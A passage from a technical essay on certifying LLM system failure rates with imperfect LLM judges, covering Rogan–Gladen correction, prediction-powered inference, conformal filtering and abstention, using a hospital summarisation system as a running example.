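The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so any error in the observed rate is multiplied by 1/J. An error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes 2 points in the estimate when J is 0.5 and 10 points when J is 0.1. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected score.

That is sensible, but a high J does not guarantee a useful judge. The strict judge in the table has a J of 0.83 and the lenient one only 0.49, yet they give nearly the same results under every method except plain PPI. When only 10% of outputs fail, nine outputs in ten are good, and an FPR of 0.12 produces more false alarms than there are real failures. For PPI++, the relevant quantity is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the doctors', which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* gives as

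ρ² = J² × π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)]

At a failure rate of 10%, ρ² is 0.39 for the lenient judge and 0.38 for the strict one. Unlike J, ρ² depends on how common failures are. A low J is still a good reason for caution, but a hospital choosing between judges when failures are rare should also look at ρ².

J is also hard to measure. With 40 labelled failures, the 95% interval for the lenient judge runs from about 0.33 to 0.65.

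### Error rates borrowed from another model

Human labels are expensive. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new prompt or model, provided the rates stay the same. Fiedler tested what happens when they change. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could check every estimate.

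On biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Source of the labels | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Each model's own answers | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
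| PPI++ | Each model's own answers | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared correction reversed the true order and landed even further from the truth than the raw scores, yet its interval excluded zero by a wide margin. This happened because the judge wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. With Qwen's error rates, the formula treated nearly all of Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real mistakes and then divided by a J of 0.38. It put Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

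In general, if a hospital corrects system A's score with error rates measured on system B, the bias in A's estimated failure rate is

[ (1 − π) × (A's FPR − B's FPR) + π × (A's TPR − B's TPR) ] / B's J

where π is A's true failure rate. The same mistake can produce a false certificate. Suppose a new prompt fails 15% of the time, but its failures are subtler, so the judge's TPR drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The judge would then flag 3.85% of its summaries. If the hospital kept the old pass mark of 4.3%, it would probably certify the prompt.

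PPI++ ranked the models correctly on the biology questions, but its interval lay entirely above the true lead. Fiedler takes this as a warning against trusting any estimate when the judge is so poor. Poor judging can't be the whole explanation, though, because PPI++ gives a weak judge little weight and relies on the labels. The labelled questions, a random third of the total, may have favoured Gemma by chance.

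PPI++ can't avoid the problem by reusing labels either. To be right on average for a model with a different failure rate, it must count each extra percentage point of flagged outputs as 1/J percentage points of true failures. This requires λ = 1/J, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ is then identical to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

Fiedler proposes comparing J between the two systems and not sharing error rates if J clearly differs. This check would have worked on biology, where J was far lower for Gemma than for Qwen. It would have failed on maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when the two models were practically tied. The check would also be weak for the hospital. With 400 labels per prompt, 40 of them failures, the difference in J between two prompts has a margin of about ±0.22, so the hospital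 could easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Once it has labels for both prompts, it no longer needs to share error rates and can use PPI++ on each.

### Guarantees that hold in finite samples

The formulas so far treat averages as normally distributed, an approximation that is worst when the labelled set contains few failures. If it contained five and the judge caught all five, the *Noisy but Valid* formula would give a TPR of exactly 1 with no uncertainty, although a judge with a TPR of 0.55 would catch all five one time in 20. Feng and colleagues describe their error control as finite-sample, but their theorem limits the chance of a wrong pass to 5% plus an unspecified multiple of terms such as 1/√(failures labelled). With 40 failures, that term is 0.16, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out a wrong-pass rate well above 5%. Their simulations are better evidence that the test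 works at ordinary sample sizes. For very small sets or rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial limits.

The hospital could build an exact version by splitting δ among exact lower limits on the TPR and the FPR and an exact upper limit on the observed rate. The system passes if the upper limit is below the α′ calculated from the two lower limits. This test is valid at any sample size if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same on both sets. But in the worked example, a system would have to fail less than about 4% of the time to expect to pass, which is much stricter than the requirement when using the human labels alone.

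PPI adapts to finite samples more easily. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, pair each human label with its own block of judged outputs. With 400 labels and 10,000 judged outputs, each block has 25. For each label, they compute

W = average judged loss in the block + human loss − judged loss on the same output

The 400 values of W are independent and their expected value is the true risk, so the hospital can apply any bound for bounded losses. But W can range from −1 to 2, which would triple Hoeffding's margin from about 0.06 to 0.18, too wide for a 10% limit. The researchers recommend the betting bound, which adapts to how much the values vary.

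For pass-or-fail losses, they also offer a version that uses exact binomial limits. The true failure rate can't exceed the rate of flags plus the rate of missed failures, so the hospital bounds each and adds the two limits. The sum doesn't subtract false alarms, so this version suits judges that raise few. In the worked example, with most of δ allocated to the missed failures, a system would be expected to pass if its failure rate were below about 6.6%. An exact test on the 400 human labels alone allows 29 failures, or 7.25%, so the lenient judge doesn't help here either.

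Einbinder and colleagues compared these versions on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. An image classifier supplied the machine labels, and the task was to produce sets of labels that missed the right one at most 15% of the time. The method was supposed to keep within this limit in at least 90% of repetitions. With 130 human labels, the normal approximation exceeded the limit in 18% of repetitions. The finite-sample versions exceeded it in no more than the permitted 10%. Of these, the binomial version was tighter with few human labels, and the betting version was tighter with many.

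Finite-sample guarantees also make it harder to choose λ, because the hospital can't simply tune it on the same labels it uses for the bound. Einbinder and colleagues keep λ at 1 unless there are spare labels. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) avoids this problem by extending the betting idea. Its gambler divides the stake among many values of λ between 0 and 1. After each human label, the values that have earned the most get a larger share of the next bet. Each bet depends only on earlier labels, so the guarantee still holds at any sample size.

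In one simulation, the true risk was 10% and the limit was 12%. The bets settled on a λ of about 0.9 when the judge was 99% accurate, about 0.5 when it was 90% accurate, and 0 when it was 70% accurate. Park and colleagues prove that, on average, their method needs no more human labels than either plain PPI or human labels alone, but only when δ is small enough, and they don't guarantee this at the usual δ of 5%.

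They also used the method to choose the smallest version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10% in performance on trivia questions. Compressing a language model saves memory but can make it less accurate. In some of the 500 repetitions, choosing by uncorrected averages selected a version that lost more than 10%, whether the averages came from human labels or from a larger Llama model acting as judge. The methods with guarantees stayed within the limit, but plain PPI sometimes selected a larger model than human labels alone would have allowed, because a poor judge made the test too conservative.

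*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* accounts for the uncertain error rates by estimating the failure rate, TPR and FPR together. It chooses the values that best fit both datasets, but keeps the TPR and FPR within ranges derived from the human labels. The default is a 75% range, which for the lenient judge's TPR would be about 0.41 to 0.59. On real datasets, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%.

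The paper's estimate is meant to be closer to the truth on average, even though it has some bias. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't turn bounded judge error into a certificate. If the error rates are fixed at wrong values, collecting more data doesn't remove the resulting bias, and when failures are rare, a wrong FPR distorts the estimate most. A hospital that was sure the TPR was at least 0.4 could get a certificate more simply. The true failure rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by 0.4, so an upper limit of 4% on the flag rate would guarantee a true failure rate of at most 10%.

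| Method | Guarantee | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test on human labels | Any sample size | From the system under test |
| Rogan–Gladen interval | Approximate | From any system with the same TPR and FPR |
| *Noisy but Valid* test | Approximate | From any system with the same TPR and FPR |
| PPI and PPI++ with normal intervals | Approximate | From the system under test |
| Einbinder and colleagues, betting or binomial version | Any sample size | From the system under test |
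| Park and colleagues | Any sample size | From the system under test |

None of these guarantees covers a search over many prompts by itself, so a hospital that tests several still has to correct for that.

### The labels have to be right

Every method here assumes the human labels are correct. If doctors overlook a third of the failures, a system that fails 12% of the time will appear to fail 8% of the time, and with enough labels PPI++ will certify that it fails at most 10% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate inherits any bias in the human labels, and they leave cases where people disagree for future work. The translation studies showed that hurried annotators can miss most of the errors that careful ones find, so the hospital may gain more from 200 careful labels than from 400 quick ones.

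The labels also have to cover summaries that the judge passed. The lenient judge passes half of all failures, so doctors who read only the flagged summaries would find its few false alarms and none of the failures it missed, and they would conclude that the judge is too strict. A random sample avoids this error. The hospital can also sample flagged summaries more heavily, since they contain the most failures per page, if it records each summary's chance of being chosen and weights the labels accordingly.

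Finally, the correction can be wrong if the same labels were used to choose the judge or if they are out of date. If the hospital tries five grading prompts for the judge on the same 400 summaries and keeps the one that agrees best with the doctors, the measured error rates will look lower than they are. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the number of judges tried. Labels from last spring may no longer apply, because a new model version or a different mix of patients can change the failure rate, the judge's error rates or both.

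## Filtering and abstaining with an imperfect score

The corrections so far use the judge to help estimate how often the system fails. The hospital can instead use the judge only to decide which summaries reach the doctors, and compute the loss from human labels on the summaries that pass. A mistake by the judge then lets a bad summary pass or holds back a good one, but it doesn't change the loss that either summary receives.

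We return to the system that fails 15% of the time. This table shows what happens if the hospital withholds every summary that a judge flags. The first two judges are the lenient and strict ones from earlier, and the third flags a tenth of the summaries at random.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and withheld | 8.35% | 24.5% | 10% |
| True failure rate among released summaries | 8.2% | 1.0% | 15% |

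The hospital wrongly certified this system at α = 10% when it used the lenient judge to measure losses, and it would have rejected even a perfect system if it had used the strict judge. Both judges bring the true failure rate below 10% when used as filters. The random judge doesn't help, but the hospital would see that from the doctors' labels and release nothing. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same behaviour for conformal methods, where a poor score can make a guarantee vacuous without making it false. Its framework also lets people decide which outputs are acceptable, with or without a reference answer.

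If the true failure rate among released summaries is 8.2%, doctors would still have to read and label about 750 of them for the hospital to have an even chance of getting an exact binomial upper limit below 10%.

### Conformal tail risk control

A filter can also limit tail risk. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the system writes several candidate replies to each calibration prompt, and people rate every candidate. The filter keeps the candidates whose machine score is below a threshold λ, where a higher score means a worse reply. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among the kept candidates. If the filter keeps none, the system declines to answer and the loss is 0.

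Suppose one prompt has three candidates:

| Candidate | Machine score | Human rating (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0.2 the filter keeps only A, and the loss is 0.2. At λ = 0.5 it also keeps B, and the loss rises to 0.7. The machine score ranks these replies badly, but the loss still accounts for B once the filter keeps it. Raising λ can only add candidates, so it never lowers the loss.

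For each λ, the method computes an upper limit on CVaR by adding 1.645 standard errors to the sample's CVaR (for δ = 0.05). Starting from the strictest threshold, it loosens λ for as long as the limit stays at or below α. Because the loss is that of the worst candidate that passes, the bound holds whichever passing candidate the system delivers. The system could pick the one with the best helpfulness score, for example. Re-ranking by a flawed metric undermines a bound computed from that metric, but it doesn't affect this one.

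The main theorem places no condition on the machine score, which can differ from human judgments in any way. The theorem holds only as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit, even though the paper's introduction claims finite-sample control. It also assumes that the losses vary continuously, which pass-or-fail verdicts do not. Chen and colleagues tested two alternatives that are valid for finite samples, based on the confidence bands behind the earlier CVaR bounds. Both were more conservative and required the system to generate more replies.

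In the experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts from a dataset designed to provoke toxic text. Ratings from Detoxify, the classifier that Zollo and colleagues used as a loss, stood in for human ratings. For the machine scores, the researchers retrained Detoxify on skewed samples of comments, which gave three versions whose rank correlations with the original were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78. CVaR stayed within the target for all three. The higher the correlation, the fewer replies the system had to generate on average before one passed. In this design, a better metric therefore reduces the number of replies needed without changing the guarantee.

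The experiment is a fair test of the statistics, but it gives little evidence of how the method would work with human raters. A retrained copy of Detoxify probably shares many blind spots with the original, and a human rater would not. Collecting human ratings would also be a serious obstacle, because the researchers calibrated on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each, which could require 192,000 ratings.

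The system can also need many attempts on some prompts, which average agreement doesn't show. If 90% of replies pass on half the prompts and 10% pass on the other half, then half of all replies pass, but the system needs 5.6 attempts per prompt on average.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the deployed system keep generating replies until one passes. This can break the guarantee when a prompt produces almost nothing but toxic text. During calibration, such a prompt may have counted as a harmless refusal because none of its candidates passed. With unlimited attempts, the system would eventually find a reply that passes, perhaps a toxic one that the machine score misjudged. To keep the guarantee, the system should generate only as many candidates as in calibration and decline if none of them passes.

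### Who decides what is correct

Conformal language modelling, the method of Quach and colleagues, returns extra answers to meet its guarantee. The system draws one answer at a time and discards it if its similarity to an earlier answer is above one threshold or its probability under the model is below another. It stops when its confidence in the set of answers it has kept passes a third. The researchers choose all three thresholds by testing combinations with *Learn then Test*, so that the set contains an acceptable answer with the required probability.

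In a simplified case, each attempt is acceptable with the same probability p, independently of the others. For a 90% chance of at least one acceptable answer, the system would need 4 attempts if p is 0.5 and 11 if p is 0.2. A doctor using the system would then have to work out which of the 11 answers are acceptable.

The model's own probabilities are used here only as a filter, so the guarantee holds even if they are poor. But the admission function still defines what counts as acceptable. For news summaries it was a ROUGE-L threshold, so the loss is still based on a weak metric.

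Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the doubtful claims from a single answer. GPT-4 splits each answer into claims. One of their scores counts how often a claim recurs in five fresh answers to the same question. For each calibration question, they find the lowest score threshold such that every remaining claim is true at that threshold and at every higher one. With 50 questions and α = 0.2, they would sort the 50 thresholds and use the 41st. A new question's threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions among these 50, so the chance that all its remaining claims are true is at least 41/51, or 80.4%.

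Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research, so they labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions per dataset themselves, using Google to check the facts. On short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly 25% to 80% and kept about half of the claims. Individual results varied because the calibration sets were small. Across repeated splits of the data in half, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

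The loss counts only false claims, which suits biographies better than patients' questions. If the filter deletes a true statement that the patient is allergic to penicillin, the summary still passes, as would an empty summary. If doctors counted omissions as failures, there might be no safe threshold, because deleting everything would also be a failure.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the method scores each claim independently, so the filter could keep a line of a mathematical solution and delete the step that justified it.

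*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter on systems that answer from supplied reference material. At high factuality targets, many answers lost so much content that they were of little use. The guarantee also failed when the inputs changed or included distractors. The paper recommends reporting factuality separately for non-empty answers. If 40% of answers are empty and 75% of the others contain no false claims, the usual measure gives 85% because it counts empty answers as factual.

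In most of these experiments, GPT-5-nano labeled which claims were true, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. The guarantee therefore applies to GPT-5-nano's labels rather than to human ones.

In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add a gate that releases or withholds each of a language model's answers. The gate's score measures how closely an answer agrees with other answers to the same question, so it needs no reference answer when the system is in use. But to calibrate the gate, they measure factual errors as one minus a BERTScore against reference answers. Which released answers count as wrong therefore depends on an embedding metric that can fail to distinguish "before" from "after".

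Their guarantee also uses a different denominator. It limits the average loss over all answers, counting withheld ones as zero, so withholding more answers lowers the average. With a limit of 10% and a gate that releases only a fifth of the answers, half of the released answers could be wrong. The tail method has a similar weakness because it also counts refusals as zero. If the system refuses half of all prompts, the worst tenth of prompts corresponds to the worst fifth of the answers users receive. The hospital should therefore decide in advance whether its limit applies to all messages or only those that get a summary.

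### Judges that abstain

A judge can withhold its verdict when its confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate*, by Jung and colleagues (2025), did this for comparisons between two answers. According to *SCOPE*, the method prompts the judge to imitate five annotators, each with a few example verdicts, and uses their rate of agreement as the confidence score. A threshold set with human preferences then limits how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people.

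*SCOPE* reaches its confidence score with two calls to the judge. It shows the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that simply prefers the first position ends up near 50% and abstains. To set the threshold, it requires

errors among accepted verdicts − α × number accepted ≤ −1

At α = 0.10, the judge can make at most 9 errors in 100 accepted calibration verdicts. The 1 on the right-hand side allows for an error on the next, unseen comparison.

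On three benchmarks of human preferences, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%, just under the 10% target. The guarantee covers only the average over calibration samples, so the error could exceed 10% for some of them. The error it bounds can also rise or fall as the threshold loosens, which the usual proof of conformal risk control does not allow. The exact guarantee may therefore need a more careful argument, despite the good experimental results.

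The experiments also left out every pair that people rated as a tie. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which pairs people would call ties, and a judge is least likely to match a human verdict on those pairs.

When a judge chooses among more than two answers, its confidence is a less reliable guide to whether people would agree with its choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge of summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless. Their method first makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. It then either abstains or picks one answer from the list, with an error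 rate of at most ε when the favourite is on it. With this method, the stricter threshold gave lower agreement in 8% of pairs or fewer.

The combined guarantee is (1 − α)(1 − ε), or 81% if both are 0.10. It also assumes that the shortlist misses the favourite less often when the judge is confident, which the researchers checked only empirically. They present the broken ordering as a threat to the earlier guarantee too, but Kotte proves that testing thresholds in a fixed sequence is valid even if risk doesn't rise steadily along it. A poor ordering should therefore mainly make the test stop early, so that the judge abstains more often than it needs to.

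In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a judge model first grades an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and grades the answer again. It abstains if its uncertainty is still above a second threshold. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge and α = 0.20, about 45% of the verdicts on trivia answers needed no search.

The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs on the calibration data, so the paper adds a more cautious Bonferroni version. In these experiments, the true labels came from exact matching, word overlap or another Qwen model.

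Even with perfect labels, a limit on a judge's error rate can understate the share of bad outputs among those it approves. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 summaries, approves 500, and is wrong about 100. Its error rate is 10%, but if all 100 mistakes are approvals, 20% of the approved summaries are bad. A hospital that releases only approved summaries should therefore calibrate on the approvals alone.

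### The least a filter must withhold

If the unfiltered system is too unreliable, the hospital has to withhold a certain share of its outputs whatever method it uses. Let μ be the mean loss before filtering and p the share of outputs that the filter releases. The released outputs may have a mean loss of at most α, so they contribute at most αp to μ. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − p, because no loss exceeds 1. Therefore

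μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

Kotte calls this the abstention floor. In that study, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a mean loss of 0.24 when it extracted names from news text. With α = 0.10, the floor is 0.14/0.90, or about 15.6%. If 240 of 1,000 pass-or-fail outputs were failures, a perfect filter would withhold 156 failures and release 844 outputs, of which 84, just under 10%, would be failures. For the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters and a mean loss of 0.42, the floor is 35.6%.

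Only a better model or a looser target can lower the floor; more data, a tighter bound or a better score can't. Real filters usually have to withhold more than the floor because they also hold back good outputs, and some can't reach the target at all. If the lenient judge screened a system that fails 24% of the time, 13.8% of the released outputs would still be failures. The strict judge would reduce that to 1.8%, but it would withhold 32% of the outputs, about twice the floor.

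The filter can withhold fewer outputs if the limit applies to all inputs, as in the method of Pang and colleagues. The minimum is then μ − α, or 14% in the example. After withholding 140 failures out of 1,000 outputs, the system would release 860, and 11.6% of those would be wrong.

The best bound certified 80 of the 716 combinations in Kotte's June 2026 study. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data, and over five random splits only one of 409 certificates did. Where the mean loss was above α, no certified filter withheld less than the floor. Even at α = 0.40, the best bound certified only 28% of the combinations for name extraction and 13% for question answering.

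The quality of the confidence score determines how close a filter can get to the floor. The best general score was self-consistency, which measures how often repeated answers agree. On trivia questions, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 82% of the time. Scores based on the model's token probabilities were often little better than chance. Combining several scores certified no cases beyond those that individual scores had certified.

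For free-text summaries, the hospital would need doctors to estimate μ. If it relied on the lenient judge's estimate of 8.35% for the system that truly fails 15% of the time, it would conclude that it could meet a 10% limit without withholding any summaries, when it would actually have to withhold at least 5.6% of them.

### Thresholds on new data

A filter depends on its calibration data even when people supplied the labels. The thresholds that Kotte tested exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets, such as from trivia questions to a harder set of search queries. A method that continually adjusts its threshold based on observed losses did no better at any of seven adjustment speeds. The few runs that stayed within the limit withheld nearly everything.

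These tests were demanding. Mean losses on the new datasets ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, so even a perfect filter would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of the outputs. The adjusting method helped considerably under milder changes. When the data drifted over time, it reduced violations from 15 of 25 cases to 1.

One monitor had no violations in the 16 transfers. It releases outputs only while the evidence so far supports the limit, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of them. But it needs the true loss for every output, including those it withholds. The hospital would have to have doctors check every summary, which removes most of the reason for using a filter. Kotte proves that a method that observes losses only for released outputs cannot guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing.

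## What a better metric adds to a bound on deployed behaviour

Zollo and colleagues expected better metrics to strengthen their guarantees directly, but whether they do depends on how the hospital uses the metric. Suppose the hospital replaces its lenient judge with one that catches 90% of failures instead of 50% and still wrongly flags only 1% of good summaries.

If the judge's uncorrected verdicts serve as the loss, switching from the lenient judge to the new one raises the certified limit. For the system that truly fails 15% of the time, the lenient judge gave an observed failure rate of 8.35% and a limit of 9.6%, while the new judge gives 14.35% and 15.6%. Hoeffding's margin is 1.2 points in both cases. The new limit is much closer to the true rate, but a manager who looked only at the limit would think the guarantee had become weaker.

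Although catching more failures raises the limit, reducing false alarms lowers it. If the strict judge's FPR fell from 0.12 to 0.02, the limit for a system that fails 3% of the time would drop from 15.7% to 6.0%.

Limits on different losses are therefore not comparable. Suppose one hospital advertises a limit of 9.6% under the lenient judge and another a limit of 12% under the new one. With 10,000 summaries each, the first system fails about 15% of the time and the second about 11%, so a buyer comparing the limits would pick the worse system. A hospital that wants a low limit also has a reason to keep its lenient judge.

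Used as a filter, the new judge lets the hospital release more summaries at the same standard. If the hospital wants at most 2% of released summaries to be failures, and the system fails 15% of the time, even a perfect filter would have to withhold 13.3% of summaries. The new judge withholds 14.35%, leaving a failure rate of 1.75% among those released. The strict judge also meets the target but withholds 24.5%, and the lenient judge can't meet it.

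### How many labels a better judge saves

When the hospital corrects its estimate with human labels, a better judge makes each label count for more. Write Y for the doctors' loss on a summary and F for the judge's. If the judge has scored so many summaries that its average is known almost exactly, the variance of the PPI++ estimate from n human labels is

[ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, F) + λ² Var(F) ] / n

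The best weight is λ = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), which leaves

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the two losses across summaries. So n labels with the judge are worth n/(1 − ρ²) labels without it. The last column below gives the 95% margin with 400 labels and a failure rate of 10%.

| Correlation ρ | Each label is worth | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 label | 2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.3 labels | 2.1 points |
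| 0.8 | 2.8 labels | 1.5 points |
| 0.95 | 10 labels | 0.8 points |

Most of the benefit comes when the correlation is high. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would look respectable in many meta-evaluations, but it saves only a quarter of the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) identifies PPI++ with the generalised regression estimator, which survey statisticians have long used to make an average measured on a small sample more precise, using easily obtained information about the whole population.

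For the hospital, ρ² at a failure rate of 10% rises from 0.39 with the lenient judge to 0.80 with the new one, so each label is worth about 5 instead of 1.6. The next table repeats the earlier comparison, with 400 human labels, 40 of them failures, and 10,000 judged summaries. Each figure is the true failure rate below which a system is expected to pass at α = 10%.

| Method | TPR 0.5 | TPR 0.9 |
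|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| *Noisy but Valid* test | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| PPI++ | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | 9.2% | 9.4% |

With the lenient judge, the test that Feng and colleagues designed was worse than ignoring the judge, but with the new judge it is clearly better. The bottom row hardly changes, because a hospital that knew a judge's error rates exactly could correct for even a poor judge's errors quite well. The new judge helps mainly because uncertainty about its error rates weakens the test less.

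These figures assume that the hospital has enough labels to find a good λ. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the method, describes it as always improving on human labels alone, but proves this only for very large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with small samples of normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400, so a team with 20 labels could lose precision by using a weak judge, but the hospital, with 400, runs little risk of this.

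Mani and colleagues also found that the usual version, which uses the same labels to choose λ and to compute the estimate, is slightly biased and tends to produce intervals that are too narrow, which is a serious fault in a certificate. The standard remedy is to choose λ on half the labels, compute the estimate on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. Park and colleagues' betting method also avoids the problem.

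### Noisy labels limit the saving

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) tried this kind of correction before language model judges existed. They collected 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to search questions, then combined them with metrics such as ROUGE-L. This reduced the labelling cost by only 7% to 13%.

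The metrics were one reason. On one question-answering system, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.31 with human judgement. Across all the systems, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE-L below 0.5.

Disagreement among the raters was the other reason. Let γ be the variance between raters judging the same output, divided by the variance between outputs, and let ρ now be the metric's correlation with the average verdict of many raters. Chaganty and colleagues show that each label is then worth

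(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For ratings of overall quality, γ was 1.0, so even a perfect metric could at most halve the number of labels needed. The hospital can use the metric to see which summaries are better than others, but it still needs noisy raters to establish the average level. On SummEval, where only about 22% of the variation between grades came from the summaries, a perfect metric would make each grade as informative as 1.28 grades without a metric.

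Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ to 0.36 by asking people to correct each summary and measuring how much they changed it. This raises the cap for a perfect metric to 3.8. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings, and they measure something slightly different. The hospital would have to check that the amount of editing reflects what it cares about, since correcting a wrong drug name takes only one edit.

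### A judge no better than the system

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method that uses random samples of labels and verdicts can save more labels than PPI++ with the best λ. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed for a given precision, however many outputs it scores.

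The condition is easier to recognise in terms of flags. The judge's errors are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, while the system's failures are those the judge misses plus those it catches. The judge therefore makes at least as many errors as the system when its false alarms equal or outnumber the failures it catches, that is, when at least half of its flags are wrong. This happens when the system's failure rate is no higher than

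FPR / (TPR + FPR)

The threshold is about 11% for the strict judge and 1.1% for the new one, so the limit applies to the strict judge when the system fails 10% of the time. If the hospital improved its system until it failed only 1% of the time, the limit would apply to the new judge too, and each label would be worth 1.7 instead of 5. The judge would be no worse than before, but with a 1% false alarm rate it would now raise more false alarms than it caught failures. Reducing false alarms therefore matters more than the size of the FPR suggests when certifying a very low failure rate or a bound on rare, severe errors.

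In experiments with the leading models of 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that pass-or-fail verdicts saved more than half the labels only when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts saved almost half the labels for some models but never reached half. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts saved more. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the probabilities saved slightly more than half the labels on a model about 5% less accurate, but less than half on Claude 3.5, which was stronger.

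Today's judges are far better, but so are the systems they grade, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare. It stops applying when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a judge that can look up the patient's medication list may find a wrong drug name much more reliably than the system avoids writing one. Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit, under which each label can be worth up to four labels without the judge if the judge makes half as many errors as the system.

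High agreement between a judge and doctors doesn't guarantee that the hospital will need fewer labels. If the doctors and the judge each reject 10% of summaries independently, they agree 82% of the time and the metric gap is zero. But the judge's verdicts contain no information about which summaries are bad, so ρ is 0 and the hospital needs as many labels as it would without the judge.

### Sampling error, conversations and individual patients

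The number of messages the hospital has limits how much even a perfect judge can help. If the hospital has 1,000 messages and doctors label 400 of the summaries, a perfect judge can score the other 600, making each label worth 2.5 labels used without a judge. With the new judge, each label is worth 1.9, compared with 5 when the supply of messages is almost unlimited. Writing synthetic messages would increase the supply, but the bound would then apply to synthetic messages.

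A bound on failures per conversation needs a sample of whole conversations. Suppose a medical chatbot fails on 2% of its replies. If failures were independent, 18% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. Without independence, the share could be as high as 20%, and even that limit holds only if the 2% applies to each turn. It may not, because a patient's fifth message depends on the first four replies, and a chatbot that misunderstands a symptom early on makes later messages harder to answer correctly.

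The hospital can avoid this problem by treating each conversation as one output, with a loss of 1 if any reply is harmful. It would then need several hundred conversations with the system it plans to deploy, since patients would respond differently to a different chatbot.

A limit on the average gives no assurance to a particular patient, even with perfect scores. If the hospital can identify the groups it is worried about, it can compute a separate limit for each. At 400 labels per group, ten groups would need 4,000 labels. A better judge reduces that number, but the hospital has to measure the judge's errors within each group, because those errors may differ between groups. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge's performance is uneven across the evaluation set.

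A judge's errors can also change as the system improves. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case for questions with two possible answers. If a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, two newer models might both get those 80 right, with model A also getting 5 of the other 20 right and model B getting 10. Their true scores are 85 and 90. But on those 20 questions the judge marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so it gives A 95 and B 90. If all the models are strictly better than the judge in this way, the judge reverses their order completely. A judge that was adequate for last year's system could therefore count some of this year's improvements as failures.

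### When the mix of inputs changes

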